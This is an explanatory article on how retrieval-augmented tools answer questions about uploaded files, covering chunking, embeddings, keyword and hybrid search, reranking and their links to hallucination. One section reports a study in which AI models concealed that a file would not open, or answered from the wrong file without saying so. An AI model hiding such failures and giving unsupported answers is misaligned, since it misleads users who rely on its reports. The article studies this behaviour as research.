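# Question answering over several uploaded documents: how the choice of passages affects hallucination

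## How a tool answers questions about uploaded files

AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM commonly let users upload files and ask questions about them in ordinary language. The tool writes an answer, usually with references to the files. If the files are short, the tool can give all of them to the AI model that writes the answer. If they are long, it usually selects passages that look relevant, and the model answers from those alone. Many errors begin with that selection, because the model may receive passages that are out of date or lack the answer and still write a confident reply.

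The tool uses a large language model, a program that developers first train to predict the next word in a huge body of text and then to follow instructions. The model gains a lot of general knowledge from training, so it can produce a plausible answer about a contract it has never received. It processes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens make about 75 English words.

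The context is all the text the model has available when it writes, and the context window is the maximum size of that text. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the answer counts toward the limit, which is one million tokens for some Claude models and 200,000 for others. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a computer can compare the meanings of two texts by measuring the distance between their lists. One of the models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* turns any text, from a phrase to several pages, into 1,536 numbers.

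### Twelve contracts and a letter

Suppose a user uploads twelve supplier contracts. Each is about 50 pages, or 30,000 words, and contains 40,000 tokens, for a total of 480,000 tokens. The user also uploads a one-page letter in which the company and its packaging supplier agree to one change to the packaging contract, extending the time for paying an invoice from 30 days to 45. The user then asks four questions.

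1. The notice question: how much notice must the company give to end the cleaning contract? One clause in one contract holds the answer.
2. The liability question: which of the twelve suppliers has the lowest cap on its liability? The answer takes a clause from every contract.
3. The payment question: how many days does the company have to pay the packaging supplier? The contract gives 30, the letter gives 45, and the letter governs.
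4. The spending question: how much did the company spend with the packaging supplier last year? No file contains this, although the packaging contract has a price list.

These files would fit in a context window of one million tokens but not in one of 200,000. Even when they fit, selecting passages may still help, because Anthropic warns that accuracy falls as the context grows.

### From upload to answer

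Tools that select passages mostly work the same way, with three steps that happen once, at upload. First, the tool extracts plain text from formats such as PDF. It then splits the text into passages. The default in OpenAI's *Retrieval* is 800 tokens per passage, and each passage repeats the last 400 tokens of the one before, so a clause cut in half by one boundary has a good chance of appearing whole in the next passage. At that setting, each of the twelve contracts yields 99 passages, for a total of nearly 1,200, and the letter yields one. Finally, the tool computes an embedding for every passage and stores it in an index, a database built for fast lookup.

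The remaining steps happen each time the user asks something. Google's File Search tool for developers turns the question into an embedding too, then finds the passages with the closest embeddings. OpenAI illustrates the advantage over keyword matching with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no keyword with the question but has the highest similarity score of three candidates, 65%. The second-highest, at 43%, names Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon. It is on a similar subject but gives no date, so a model that received only this sentence would have to answer from memory or decline.

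Tools often also run a keyword search, which helps with exact names and clause numbers. The file search tool described in Microsoft's documentation also rewrites the question to suit the search and splits a complex question into several searches. For the liability question, that could mean one search per contract.

Next, the tool ranks the candidates and keeps the best few, sometimes using a reranker, a second model that scores each passage against the question. OpenAI's search returns at most ten passages unless the developer raises the limit, while Microsoft's tool adds up to twenty to the context. Twenty passages of 800 tokens come to 16,000 tokens, about 3% of the contracts. That is plenty for the notice question if the right clause is among them. The liability question needs a passage from each of twelve contracts, so a single search at the default limit of ten will fall short however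 good the ranking is.

The tool then puts the question and the selected passages into the model's context, and the model writes an answer with citations. In OpenAI's sample response for its file search tool, the citations name the file but do not quote the passage. A user asking about a 50-page contract would still have to find the relevant sentence and check that it supports the answer.

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, points out that any of these steps can introduce an error. In its example, Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool returned a real case that a different judge had decided. The study traces the mistake to the search. The plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short ruling used the word "judge" nine times, so the ruling's embedding was probably close to the question's. The model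 then described the case as one of Wilgarten's notable opinions.

### Where the method came from

The name for this method, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and joined a search component to a language model with 400 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They trained the two together on questions and answers, without telling the system which passages to find. In one version, the model worked out how likely an answer was given each retrieved passage separately, and the system added up the results, weighting each passage by its search score:

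p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The system got 44.5% of a standard set of questions exactly right, against 36.6% for a far larger model that answered from memory. Lewis and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the stored text, using questions about 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With Wikipedia text from the matching year, the system named about 70% of the leaders correctly. With the 2016 text, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly. Changing the stored text was therefore enough to update the answers. The system still relied on memory to some extent, since it was right 11.8% of the time on questions where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

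RAG now has a looser meaning, which in Anthropic's *Glossary* covers any system that fetches text when a question arrives and passes it into the context window. Developers usually train the search component and the language model separately. The model reads all the selected passages together, so it can compare them, but one passage can also distract from another. In OpenAI's current tool, the model also decides whether to search.

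### False, unsupported by the passages, or unsupported by the files

People use the word "hallucination" for several different faults. A statement can be false, unsupported by the passages the tool selected, or unsupported by the files as a whole. The payment question shows that a statement can have one of these faults without having them all, because the files, read together, give 45 days.

| What happens | Answer | True? | Do the selected passages support it? | Do the full files support it? |
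| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool selects the contract's payment clause and misses the letter | 30 days | No | Yes | No |
| The tool selects only delivery and warranty clauses, and the model guesses | 45 days | Yes | No | Yes |
| The tool selects the clause and the letter, but the parties later agreed on 60 days in an email that nobody uploaded | 45 days | No | Yes | Yes |

Each row needs a different fix. In the missed-letter case, the search has to improve. The model used the passages it received properly, and a better model would most likely give the same answer from them. The lucky guess is a fault in how the model writes answers, but a user who checks the answer against the letter will find nothing wrong, so the guessing will go unnoticed until a guess is wrong. No change to the tool can fix the email case, because the user has to upload the email.

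Case law offers a close parallel to the missed letter. *Hallucination-Free?* describes an answer that cited a real ruling, still in force, but relied on that ruling's account of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which had since been overruled. The study calls a correct answer "misgrounded" if its source does not support it or does not apply, even if the model repeated the retrieved text accurately. It counts both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite case, in which a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. *HalluLens* classes this true answer as a hallucination because it defines the term by consistency with the model's input and training data, and treats truth about the world separately.

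*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes unfaithful answers from factually incorrect ones by comparing each claim in an answer with a reference text. An answer is unfaithful if the reference does not support every claim. It is factually incorrect if any claim contradicts the reference or is specific and untrue. An answer that adds a true detail from outside the reference is therefore unfaithful but factually correct. This happens if the tool answers the payment question correctly but adds the name of the supplier's chief executive, which appears in no file.

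Valjakka and colleagues studied general-knowledge questions, where truth is the natural standard, and they accept that faithfulness is often the right standard for RAG. *Hallucination-Free?* also judges legal research tools against facts about the world, but suggests that tools for contract analysis call for a comparison with the input. That input could be either the selected passages or the full documents. A grader would have to read 16,000 tokens to check an answer against the selected passages and 480,000 to check it against the contracts. The shorter check would accept "30 days", but the user asked about the contracts and the letter.

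In its broadest useful sense, a hallucination is any statement that a tool presents as fact without support. This includes unsupported interpretations as well as invented names and numbers. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three tools with questions about a collection of news and legal documents, and found that most of the errors were interpretations that the documents did not support.

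### The possible outcomes

A tool can also refuse, replying that the files do not allow an answer. Whether a refusal is a success or a failure depends on the evidence. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sort cases by whether the context contains enough information for a definite answer. A passage can easily be on the right subject without meeting this standard. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question that asks which laboratory housed the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A paragraph on the meaning and causes of a 404 error is highly relevant but never mentions a laboratory.

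Crossing the state of the evidence with the tool's reply gives six outcomes.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence sufficient | The intended result | The model misreads the evidence, or the evidence is itself wrong or out of date | False refusal |
| Evidence insufficient | Missed refusal: the model guesses correctly or draws on its training | Missed refusal: the answer is a hallucination | Correct refusal |

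The spending question belongs in the bottom row whatever the tool selects, and the price list makes it harder because a model can use the figures to build a plausible total. If the tool selects only the old clause for the payment question, the context counts as sufficient under the definition that Joren and colleagues use, since the text only has to support a plausible answer, even an incorrect one. A model that reads the clause correctly will then give the wrong answer.

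People disagree about the bottom-left cell of the grid. Rashtchian and Juan score replies as correct, hallucinated or abstaining, so they count a right answer as correct whatever the context held. They note that incomplete context can still help a model by filling a gap in its knowledge. That seems fair for general-knowledge questions, but a correct guess is little use to someone checking contracts, who can't tell it from a wrong one without opening the file. Partial answers also fit the grid badly. *Hallucination-Free?* labels an accurate but incomplete answer correct, so a list of nine liability caps out of twelve would count as correct.

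How a reply is classified in the grid also depends on whether "evidence" means the selected passages or the full files. If the search for the notice question misses the termination clause and the model declines to answer, that is a correct refusal based on the passages but a false refusal based on the files. If the model instead replies that the cleaning contract contains no notice period, it makes a false claim about 50 pages after seeing only a few passages. A reply that the selected passages do not mention a notice period would be accurate, and would let the user know that it is worth searching again.

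## Turning files into searchable passages

A tool that selects passages has to read the files, split the text and build an index before anyone asks a question. Each step can lose information, and a search cannot find a clause that is missing from the index.

### What reading leaves out

Tools usually handle plain text better than anything else in a file. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, its API gives the model both the text of a PDF and an image of each page, but only the text of a Word or PowerPoint file. A chart in a Word report never reaches the model, so OpenAI recommends converting such files to PDF first. Another solution, used in *KohakuRAG* (Yeh, Ku and colleagues, 2026), is to have a vision model caption every figure and then index the captions like ordinary paragraphs.

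How a user uploads a PDF can also affect whether a chatbot analyzes its images. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can analyze the charts in a PDF attached to a chat, but may leave out images if the user saves the PDF as a project file. Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude?* says that Claude analyzes images and charts in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text of PDFs from 101 to 1,000 pages. If a user merged the twelve 50-page contracts into one 600-page PDF, Claude would not analyze any of their charts.

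A scanned page is a picture of text, so a program that only extracts embedded text gets nothing from it. Some tools can convert the picture to text. Mistral's *Work with Files and Canvas* gives the example of extracting text from a scanned invoice uploaded as an image, and handwritten notes work too. A text index can include the page only after this conversion. The letter about the packaging contract is the kind of document that people sign, scan and email. If the tool can't read the scan, a search can still find the 30-day clause but not the letter's change to 45 days.

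Some of the text in a file can also go missing. Google's help page *Add or discover new sources for your notebook* states that Gemini Notebook does not import footnotes or comments from Google files. For contracts, tracked changes matter at least as much, since a draft may show "30 days" struck out and "45 days" in its place. GC AI's *Supported File Types* states that its legal tool reads tracked changes and comments in Word files and PDFs, but only in those uploaded since August 18, 2025.

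A model may not receive every row of a large spreadsheet. OpenAI's file inputs include at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, plus a model-written summary. If the company uploaded a ledger of 5,000 payments to answer the spending question, a model that added up the rows it received could give an exact-looking total that omitted 4,000 payments. OpenAI directs developers to a separate tool for calculations like this.

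Text extraction can also appear to succeed when it has failed. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about company filings. Every section heading in these filings appears twice, once in the table of contents and once in the body. The first version of the system extracted only 40 characters for the risk section of Nvidia's filing. The developers then changed it to choose the heading with the most text after it, which recovered 114,916 characters.

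A file can stay on the user's list after the tool has lost access to it. In Gemini Notebook, a deleted Google Drive file still counts toward the source limit, although Google notes that chats no longer use it. A list of twelve contracts and a letter therefore doesn't prove that the tool searched all thirteen. The index in OpenAI's *Vector Stores* records which files failed to process, but the developer has to tell the user.

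### Answers about files that never opened

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether AI models admit that they could not open a file. They gave 11 models a set of 200 tasks, along with tools for reading files and searching the web. In one group of tasks, they told the models that a single attached file contained everything they needed, but disabled the tools for reading it. GPT-5, one of the 11 models, judged whether each final answer mentioned the failure or disclosed another source. On average, 62.5% of the answers did neither. The figure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2.

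The models did worse when the file opened but lacked the necessary information. They failed to report the problem in 76% of cases. In a third group of tasks, the researchers put a readable file with a similar name next to one the model could not read. In 54% of cases, the model answered from the wrong file without telling the user. This could easily happen to someone with twelve similar contracts, who would have no reason to suspect that an answer about the cleaning contract came from the catering contract.

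The instructions were partly responsible for these concealed failures. Many tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement for three models that had often concealed failures, the rates of concealment fell from between 87.5% and 95% to between 47.5% and 72.5%. In a separate test, telling the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual lowered the rates to between 25% and 50%. Developers who ask for only a number from a file therefore risk missing a failure, although telling the model to report failures helps.

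All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current tools. The test was also easier in one way than answering questions about indexed files, because the model received an error message when reading failed. If a file fails at upload, the model may later receive passages from the other files without an error message, so even a model that always reports errors would not report this one.

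### How long a passage should be

The figure of 99 passages per contract at OpenAI's default settings comes from a simple formula for the number of passages in a file:

(file length − overlap) ÷ (passage length − overlap)

With the default setting of 800-token passages that overlap by 400 tokens, a 40,000-token contract produces 99 passages (39,600 ÷ 400). Without the overlap it would produce only 50, so the overlap nearly doubles the size of the index. But the overlap also ensures that any clause of up to 400 tokens, or about 300 words, appears whole in at least one passage. Without the overlap, a 300-token clause would have about a 37% chance of being split. Longer clauses can be split even with the overlap, and one of 600 tokens has about an even chance of fitting into a single passage.

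Developers can choose any passage length from 100 to 4,096 tokens. Short passages match a narrow question more precisely but can leave out the surrounding text that explains them. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example in which the search found the right document, but the passages did not include its description of an online booking platform. In a contract, the definition of "notice period" could end up in a different passage from the clause that uses it.

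Long passages keep more of the surrounding text but are harder to match to a specific question. A single embedding has to represent everything in the passage, and *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) warns that the main themes of a long text obscure its details. If one passage covers insurance, confidentiality and notice, its embedding may not be especially close to that of a question about notice. Long passages also fill the context window sooner.

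In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) compared three passage lengths on a collection of contracts, merger agreements, non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies. They averaged the results over searches that returned between one and 64 passages.

| Passage length | Share of the relevant text found | Share of the retrieved text that was relevant | Share of passages from the wrong document |
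| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 characters | 23% | 11% | 21% |
| 500 characters | 42% | 11% | 19% |
| 800 characters | 43% | 8% | 35% |

They chose 500 characters as the best compromise. Longer passages have an advantage when the comparison measures the share of relevant text found, because ten long passages contain more text than ten short ones. All three lengths are far below OpenAI's default of 800 tokens, since 500 characters of English is about 125 tokens. The table therefore shows that length matters a great deal, but not whether 800 tokens suits contracts.

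Another option is to split a document at its own section breaks. In *StrucChunk*, Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026) kept each section whole where possible and put its place in the document at the top, as in "GDPR > Chapter II > Article 6". They also added short summaries of up to three other sections that the text referred to. On contracts and privacy policies, the share of relevant text found in the top eight passages rose from 24% to 48%, but the share of retrieved text that was relevant fell from 3.9% to 2.1%. These figures imply that the new method returned roughly four times as much text, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

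Sections also vary a lot in length, so *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) used fixed passages of 600 tokens instead of whole articles of law.

### Passages that could come from any contract

When a collection contains several similar files, the search can return a passage from the wrong one. Contracts reuse standard wording, and a clause in the middle rarely repeats the names of the parties. Suppose the cleaning contract says "either party may give 60 days' notice" and the security contract has the same clause with 90 days. Neither passage mentions cleaning or security, so the search has almost no basis for choosing between them. If a user asks about the cleaning contract and the search returns the security passage, the model will answer "90 days" and cite a real clause from the wrong contract.

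Reuter and colleagues found that, in a pool of 362 documents, more than 95% of the passages retrieved for questions about non-disclosure agreements came from the wrong document. One question was whether the agreement of a company called Evelozcity let the other party develop similar information independently. The top result was the heading of an agreement with a different company, ROI Corporation, although the question included Evelozcity's name.

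The 95% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it counts every retrieved passage, and a short agreement may not have enough passages to fill a long list of results. Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026), in *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the same thing on merger agreements. They found that 88% of passages came from the wrong agreement when 64 were retrieved per question, and 35% when only one was. The 35% figure is more informative because it means the top result was from the wrong agreement for about one question in three.

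Finding the right document is not enough. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) includes a test in which the model received random articles from the correct act. Its citations were accurate 37.7% of the time, compared with 47.0% when it received no text.

### Labels and summaries

The simplest fix is to add the document's name to every passage before embedding it. In *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this on 25 annual reports from five technology companies, which repeat much of their wording from year to year. They labeled each passage with details such as the company, year and section. Maniyar and colleagues added the document's name and a summary of the neighboring passages.

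| Study | Files | Measure | Without label | With label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yousuf and colleagues | Annual reports, general questions | Supporting passage in the top 5 | 33% | 55% |
| Yousuf and colleagues | Annual reports, detailed questions | Supporting passage in the top 5 | 32% | 65% |
| Maniyar and colleagues | Merger agreements | Wrong-document share of the top 16 | 76% | 11% |
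| Maniyar and colleagues | Australian court cases | Wrong-document share of the top 16 | 65% | 48% |
| Maniyar and colleagues | Privacy policies | Wrong-document share of the top 16 | 33% | 24% |

The gains are large for annual reports and merger agreements, and smaller for the other two collections. With 64 passages per question, the label made no real difference for privacy policies. In the annual reports, most of the gain came from the company and year, and removing section titles had only a modest effect. For supplier contracts, the equivalent would be the supplier's name and the date. A label can only help if the question contains something that matches it, so it would help little with "How much notice must we give?"

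Yousuf and colleagues also tested a version that is easier to maintain. It computes one embedding for the passage and another for the label, then averages them:

combined embedding = ½ × passage embedding + ½ × label embedding

The program then rescales the result to a standard length. This method put a supporting passage in the top five for 63% of general questions and 60% of detailed ones, about as well as adding the label to the text. A developer can correct a label without recomputing the passage's embedding. The study used only 120 questions, and a language model wrote the reference answers.

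A short summary can serve as the label. Reuter and colleagues had a model summarize each document in about 150 characters, then put the summary at the start of each of its passages. This roughly halved the share of retrieved passages that came from the wrong document. For the Evelozcity question, the summary named the company and the purpose of the agreement, and the search then found the right clause.

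The researchers also worked with two legal experts to write instructions for more detailed summaries, which covered points such as the parties, exclusions and duration. These generally did no better than the plain summaries. For the Evelozcity question, the search found the right agreement but returned only its opening lines. One possible reason is that the embedding has to represent both the summary and the passage, so a detailed summary can outweigh the clause itself.

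In 2024, Anthropic published a more expensive method called contextual retrieval. As Willison describes in *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a model receives the whole document together with one passage and writes a short note on where the passage fits. The tool adds the note to the passage, then does the same for every other passage. For the packaging letter, the model might write that the text changes the payment terms of the packaging contract. Anthropic reported 49% fewer failed searches, or 67% fewer when it added a reranker.

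The cost comes from processing the whole document again for every passage. One of the twelve contracts requires 99 passes over 40,000 tokens, or nearly 4 million tokens, and all twelve require about 48 million. Anthropic cut the price of the repeated text to about a tenth by storing the document between requests. Summarizing each contract once takes only twelve passes and 480,000 tokens in total, so it is the obvious first thing to try. However, a note about an individual passage can include details that a summary of the contract leaves out.

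These studies mostly measure search quality, so they give little idea of how much hallucination the labels prevent. Maniyar and colleagues did test final answers, scoring their similarity to a reference answer, with a maximum of 1. The score rose from 0.848 to 0.866, but they had also trained the model to refuse when the context was insufficient, so the labels may account for only part of the gain. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) provides indirect support for the labels. It used 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and traced most hallucinations to failed retrieval.

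### Late chunking, hierarchical indexes and filters

Tools normally split a document into passages, and the embedding model processes each one alone. Late chunking, which Günther and colleagues proposed in 2024, reverses this order. The model first processes the whole document and produces numbers for each token that reflect the surrounding text. The tool then groups the tokens into passages and combines each group's numbers into one embedding. The numbers for "either party" can therefore carry some information about the names on page one.

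Late chunking depends on how much text the embedding model can process at once. One of the models Yeh and colleagues used has a limit of about 8,000 tokens, so a 40,000-token contract would need at least five separate runs, and only the first would be sure to include page one. Reuter and colleagues did not test late chunking but list it among the methods worth comparing with their summaries.

A hierarchical index stores the same text at several levels. Yeh and colleagues used sentences, paragraphs, sections and whole documents. They computed an embedding for each sentence, then built the higher levels by averaging, with longer pieces counting for more:

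paragraph embedding = Σ (sentence length × sentence embedding) ÷ Σ sentence length

The search can match one precise sentence, and the tool can then give the model the paragraph around it. This makes the choice between short and long passages easier, but it does not by itself show which contract the passage came from. Sentence embeddings are averaged to produce the embeddings of longer passages and whole documents, but no information from the document is added to the sentence embeddings, so identical notice clauses in two contracts still get identical embeddings.

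Yeh and colleagues' system won a 2025 contest that used 32 documents totaling about 500,000 tokens, close to the size of the twelve contracts. The win is only weak evidence for hierarchical indexes, because the largest gains they reported came from putting the passages before the question in the prompt and from searching again after a refusal.

Tools can also exclude the wrong files from a search. *FinVeriQA* limits each search to the right company and its latest filing. OpenAI lets developers filter by file name or date, and users of Gemini Notebook can select individual sources or name one in the question. For the notice question, selecting the cleaning contract excludes the other eleven files.

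For the payment question, the same approach would backfire because selecting only the packaging contract excludes the letter. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes the same risk with outdated versions of a law. Searching both files and labeling the letter as an amendment to the packaging contract would work better.

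## Ranking passages and deciding which reach the model

At OpenAI's default settings, the index of the twelve contracts and the letter holds 1,189 passages, and a tool may give the model only 20 of them. The tool usually starts with a search of the whole index that takes little compute, then compares the best candidates more carefully. The notice question illustrates these steps well because only one clause answers it.

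### Rewriting the question

Many tools rewrite the question before they search. In one of OpenAI's examples, "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" becomes "primary office building height". The rewrite drops the filler but also replaces "main" with "primary", so a keyword search will no longer look for "main". Another example shortens "What are the safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials?" to "safety regulations for hazardous materials", which omits transport.

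The notice question might become "cleaning contract termination notice period". That would probably help, since contracts tend to say "terminate" where the user said "end". A version without the word "cleaning" would match all twelve contracts about equally well. OpenAI's search returns the rewritten question with the results, so a developer can check whether it has lost a word like that.

Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, tested two more elaborate kinds of rewriting on 23,088 questions about 7,318 short financial documents. In the first, called HyDE, a model writes an imaginary answer and the tool searches for text that resembles it. The share of questions with the right document in the top five fell from 58.7% to 54.4%. The researchers attribute the drop to invented figures, which pull the search toward the wrong documents. For the notice question, an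 imaginary answer of "90 days" could likewise steer the search to the security contract.

In the second method, a model writes three alternative phrasings of the question, and the tool runs an embedding search for each of the four versions and merges the results. This put the right document in the top five for 64.0% of questions, against 58.7% for a single embedding search, so the extra phrasings seem to have added about five points. Akarsu and colleagues conclude that the method hardly helps, because they compare it with a plain keyword search, which reached 64.4%.

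### Keyword search and embedding search

The standard method of keyword search is BM25, which gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question. For a passage of average length, and with the usual settings, the points for one word are:

points = rarity of the word × (2.2 × count) ÷ (count + 1.2)

A word earns more points when fewer passages contain it. Each repetition adds less than the one before, so ten mentions are worth slightly under twice as much as one. "Notice" appears throughout the contracts and earns few points, while "cleaning" is rare outside one contract and earns many. The title page of the cleaning contract could therefore outscore its termination clause, which may not contain the word "cleaning" unless the tool has added a label.

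An embedding search compares the question's list of numbers with each passage's list. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of the two lists and ignores their size:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The lists (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) both have a length of 3, so their similarity is 8 ÷ (3 × 3), or 0.89. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1.

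In OpenAI's example about the moon landing, the sentence "When I ate the moon cake, it was delicious" ranks first by keyword overlap with the question, at 40%, and last by cosine similarity, at 28%. With contracts, an embedding search is more likely to return the right kind of clause from the wrong supplier.

Two measures are common in comparisons of search methods:

recall at k = relevant passages in the top k ÷ all relevant passages

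precision at k = relevant passages in the top k ÷ k

If the top ten passages for the notice question include the one right clause, recall is 100% and precision is 10%. If the top ten for the liability question contain caps from seven of the twelve contracts, one passage each, recall is 58% and precision is 70%. Recall matters more at this stage because the model can't use a clause it isn't given, but it can ignore a surplus passage, though not always.

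Neither keyword search nor embedding search is always better. Akarsu and colleagues got higher recall from keywords, but a language model had rewritten their questions to include details such as the company's name and the year of the report. Such details help keyword search, and few users include them. *StratRAG* (2026) found the opposite on 200 questions that needed several documents, with a recall at five of 81.5% for keywords and 86.0% for embeddings. That test was fairly easy, since five documents picked at random achieved 33%. On legal tasks, *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) found almost no difference in answer accuracy, which was 37.1% with keywords and 36.8% with embeddings.

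Similarity is also a weak guide to relevance in legal text. In *LegalPincite* (2026), a collection built on European Union law, the paragraph most similar to the query was irrelevant for about 67% of 69 carefully checked queries. Keyword matching doesn't solve the problem of near-identical contracts either, because shared wording can mislead both kinds of search, as Reuter and colleagues note.

### Merging the two lists

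Since the two methods make different mistakes, many tools use both, which is called hybrid search. Their scores are on different scales, so adding them up directly would make little sense. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed ignoring the scores and using only each item's rank in each list:

merged score = Σ 1 ÷ (60 + rank)

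Suppose the tool has labeled every passage with its contract's name, and the two searches rank four passages for the notice question as follows.

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Merged score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaning contract, termination clause | 4 | 3 | 0.0315 |
| Security contract, termination clause | 9 | 1 | 0.0309 |
| Cleaning contract, title page | 1 | 12 | 0.0303 |
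| Cleaning contract, list of tasks | 2 | 30 | 0.0272 |

The right clause ranks first in the combined ranking without coming first in either list. This is possible because the constant of 60 shrinks the advantage of first place. With a constant of 3 or less, the title page would rank above the clause. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot study and found that the exact value was not critical. Akarsu and colleagues did slightly better with 10, which raised recall at five from 69.5% to 71.6%. An equally weighted average of the two searches' scores did better still, at 72.6%.

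The formula strongly favors passages that appear in both lists. If the termination clause shares no words with the question, the keyword search may not return it, and ranking first in the embedding search alone would give it a score of only 0.0164. Any passage that ranks 61st or higher in both lists would score more. OpenAI lets developers give one search more weight than the other, which can reduce this problem but makes the tool more dependent on the search with more weight.

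On balance, merging still helps. In the financial test, it raised recall at five to 69.5%, about five points above keyword search and eleven above embeddings. In *StratRAG*, it raised recall to 90.5%.

### Reranking the best candidates

Tools compute passage embeddings at upload, before the user asks a question. A reranker instead processes the question and one passage together, so it can account for how their words relate. For the notice question, it could detect that a termination clause labeled "security" concerns the wrong supplier. However, it has to process every candidate again for each new question. Fifty candidates of 800 tokens total 40,000 tokens, compared with about 950,000 for the whole index.

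A typical system narrows the choice of passages in stages. The one in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), a contest entry for questions asked during a conversation, merges the results of two searches into a list of 200 candidates, reranks the first 100 and keeps ten. The final score gives 85% of the weight to the reranker and 15% to the original search. The system also limits the reranker's input to 1,024 tokens, which leaves room for an 800-token passage but would cut off most of a 4,000-token one.

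Reranking produced the largest gain in the tests by Akarsu and colleagues. They merged the results of the two searches, gave the top 50 documents to a commercial reranker and kept the best ten.

| Method | Right document first | Right document in the top 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding search | 24.8% | 58.7% |
| Keyword search | 29.3% | 64.4% |
| Both, merged | 30.8% | 69.5% |
| Both, merged and reranked | 47.2% | 81.6% |

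A reranker cannot recover a document that the first search missed, so the number of candidates matters. Recall at five rose to 88.8% with 100 candidates but was only 45.8% with 20, much worse than with no reranker. Akarsu and colleagues attribute the low recall to the right document often being missing from the 20, but by their own figures, it was there for 87.7% of questions. Something else must have gone wrong in that test, so it is poor evidence about how many candidates a reranker needs. The study also searched whole documents averaging 920 tokens, so the gains may differ for passages cut from long contracts.

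Better search improved the answers, though by less than one would expect from the recall figures. Akarsu and colleagues gave the top five documents to GPT-4.1-mini, which found the correct number for 25.1% of questions after a keyword search and 28.2% after a merged one. When they gave it the right document, it scored only 35.0%. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 34.6% with the merged search and 40.3% with the right document. In this test, most of the wrong answers would have remained even with a perfect search.

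### Thresholds, limits and budgets

Ranking always puts some passage first, even if none is relevant. For the spending question, the packaging contract's price list might come first, followed by its payment terms. One safeguard is to discard any passage that scores below a threshold.

A score threshold only works if the score measures relevance. The merged scores in the table above depend entirely on rank, so a passage that comes first in both lists gets 0.0328 whether or not it answers the question. A reranker's score is more useful, although the price list might well pass the threshold because it is on the right subject. OpenAI lets developers set a threshold between 0 and 1 and warns that a high one may exclude useful passages. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the guide to an older version of its tool, lists a default of 0.

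The older tool gave the model at most 20 passages, totaling no more than 16,000 tokens. Twenty passages of 800 tokens each reach both limits. If a developer chose the maximum passage length of 4,096 tokens, only three full-length passages would fit.

A budget of 16,000 tokens covers at most 3.3% of the twelve contracts, and less if the selected passages overlap. Each passage repeats half of the one before it, so twenty consecutive passages from one contract cover only 8,400 tokens of text, less than 1.8% of the twelve contracts.

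These limits may no longer apply to OpenAI's current tool. OpenAI shut down the older system on August 26, 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*. Its current guide to file search mentions neither the 20-passage limit nor the token budget. Developers can choose the number of results, but the guide warns that fewer results may mean worse answers. The newer tool did keep the limit of 20 for a time. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is score_threshold going to be added to ResponsesAPI?*, shows it with a maximum of 20 results and a threshold of 0.

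Developers can raise the limit of OpenAI's separate search function from 10 results to 50. Fifty passages of 800 tokens would be 8.3% of the contracts' text. Raising the limit improves recall but also brings in more irrelevant text, which can harm the answer.

### When one file takes all the places

Each passage is scored separately, so the top 20 can all come from the same file. Long files have an advantage because they contain more passages. The packaging contract has 99 and the letter has one. If the contract discusses invoices, late payment, interest and disputed sums, passages on those topics could fill all 20 places for the payment question and leave out the letter that changes the answer. The overlap between passages makes this more likely, because most sentences in a contract appear in two passages and a single clause can take two places.

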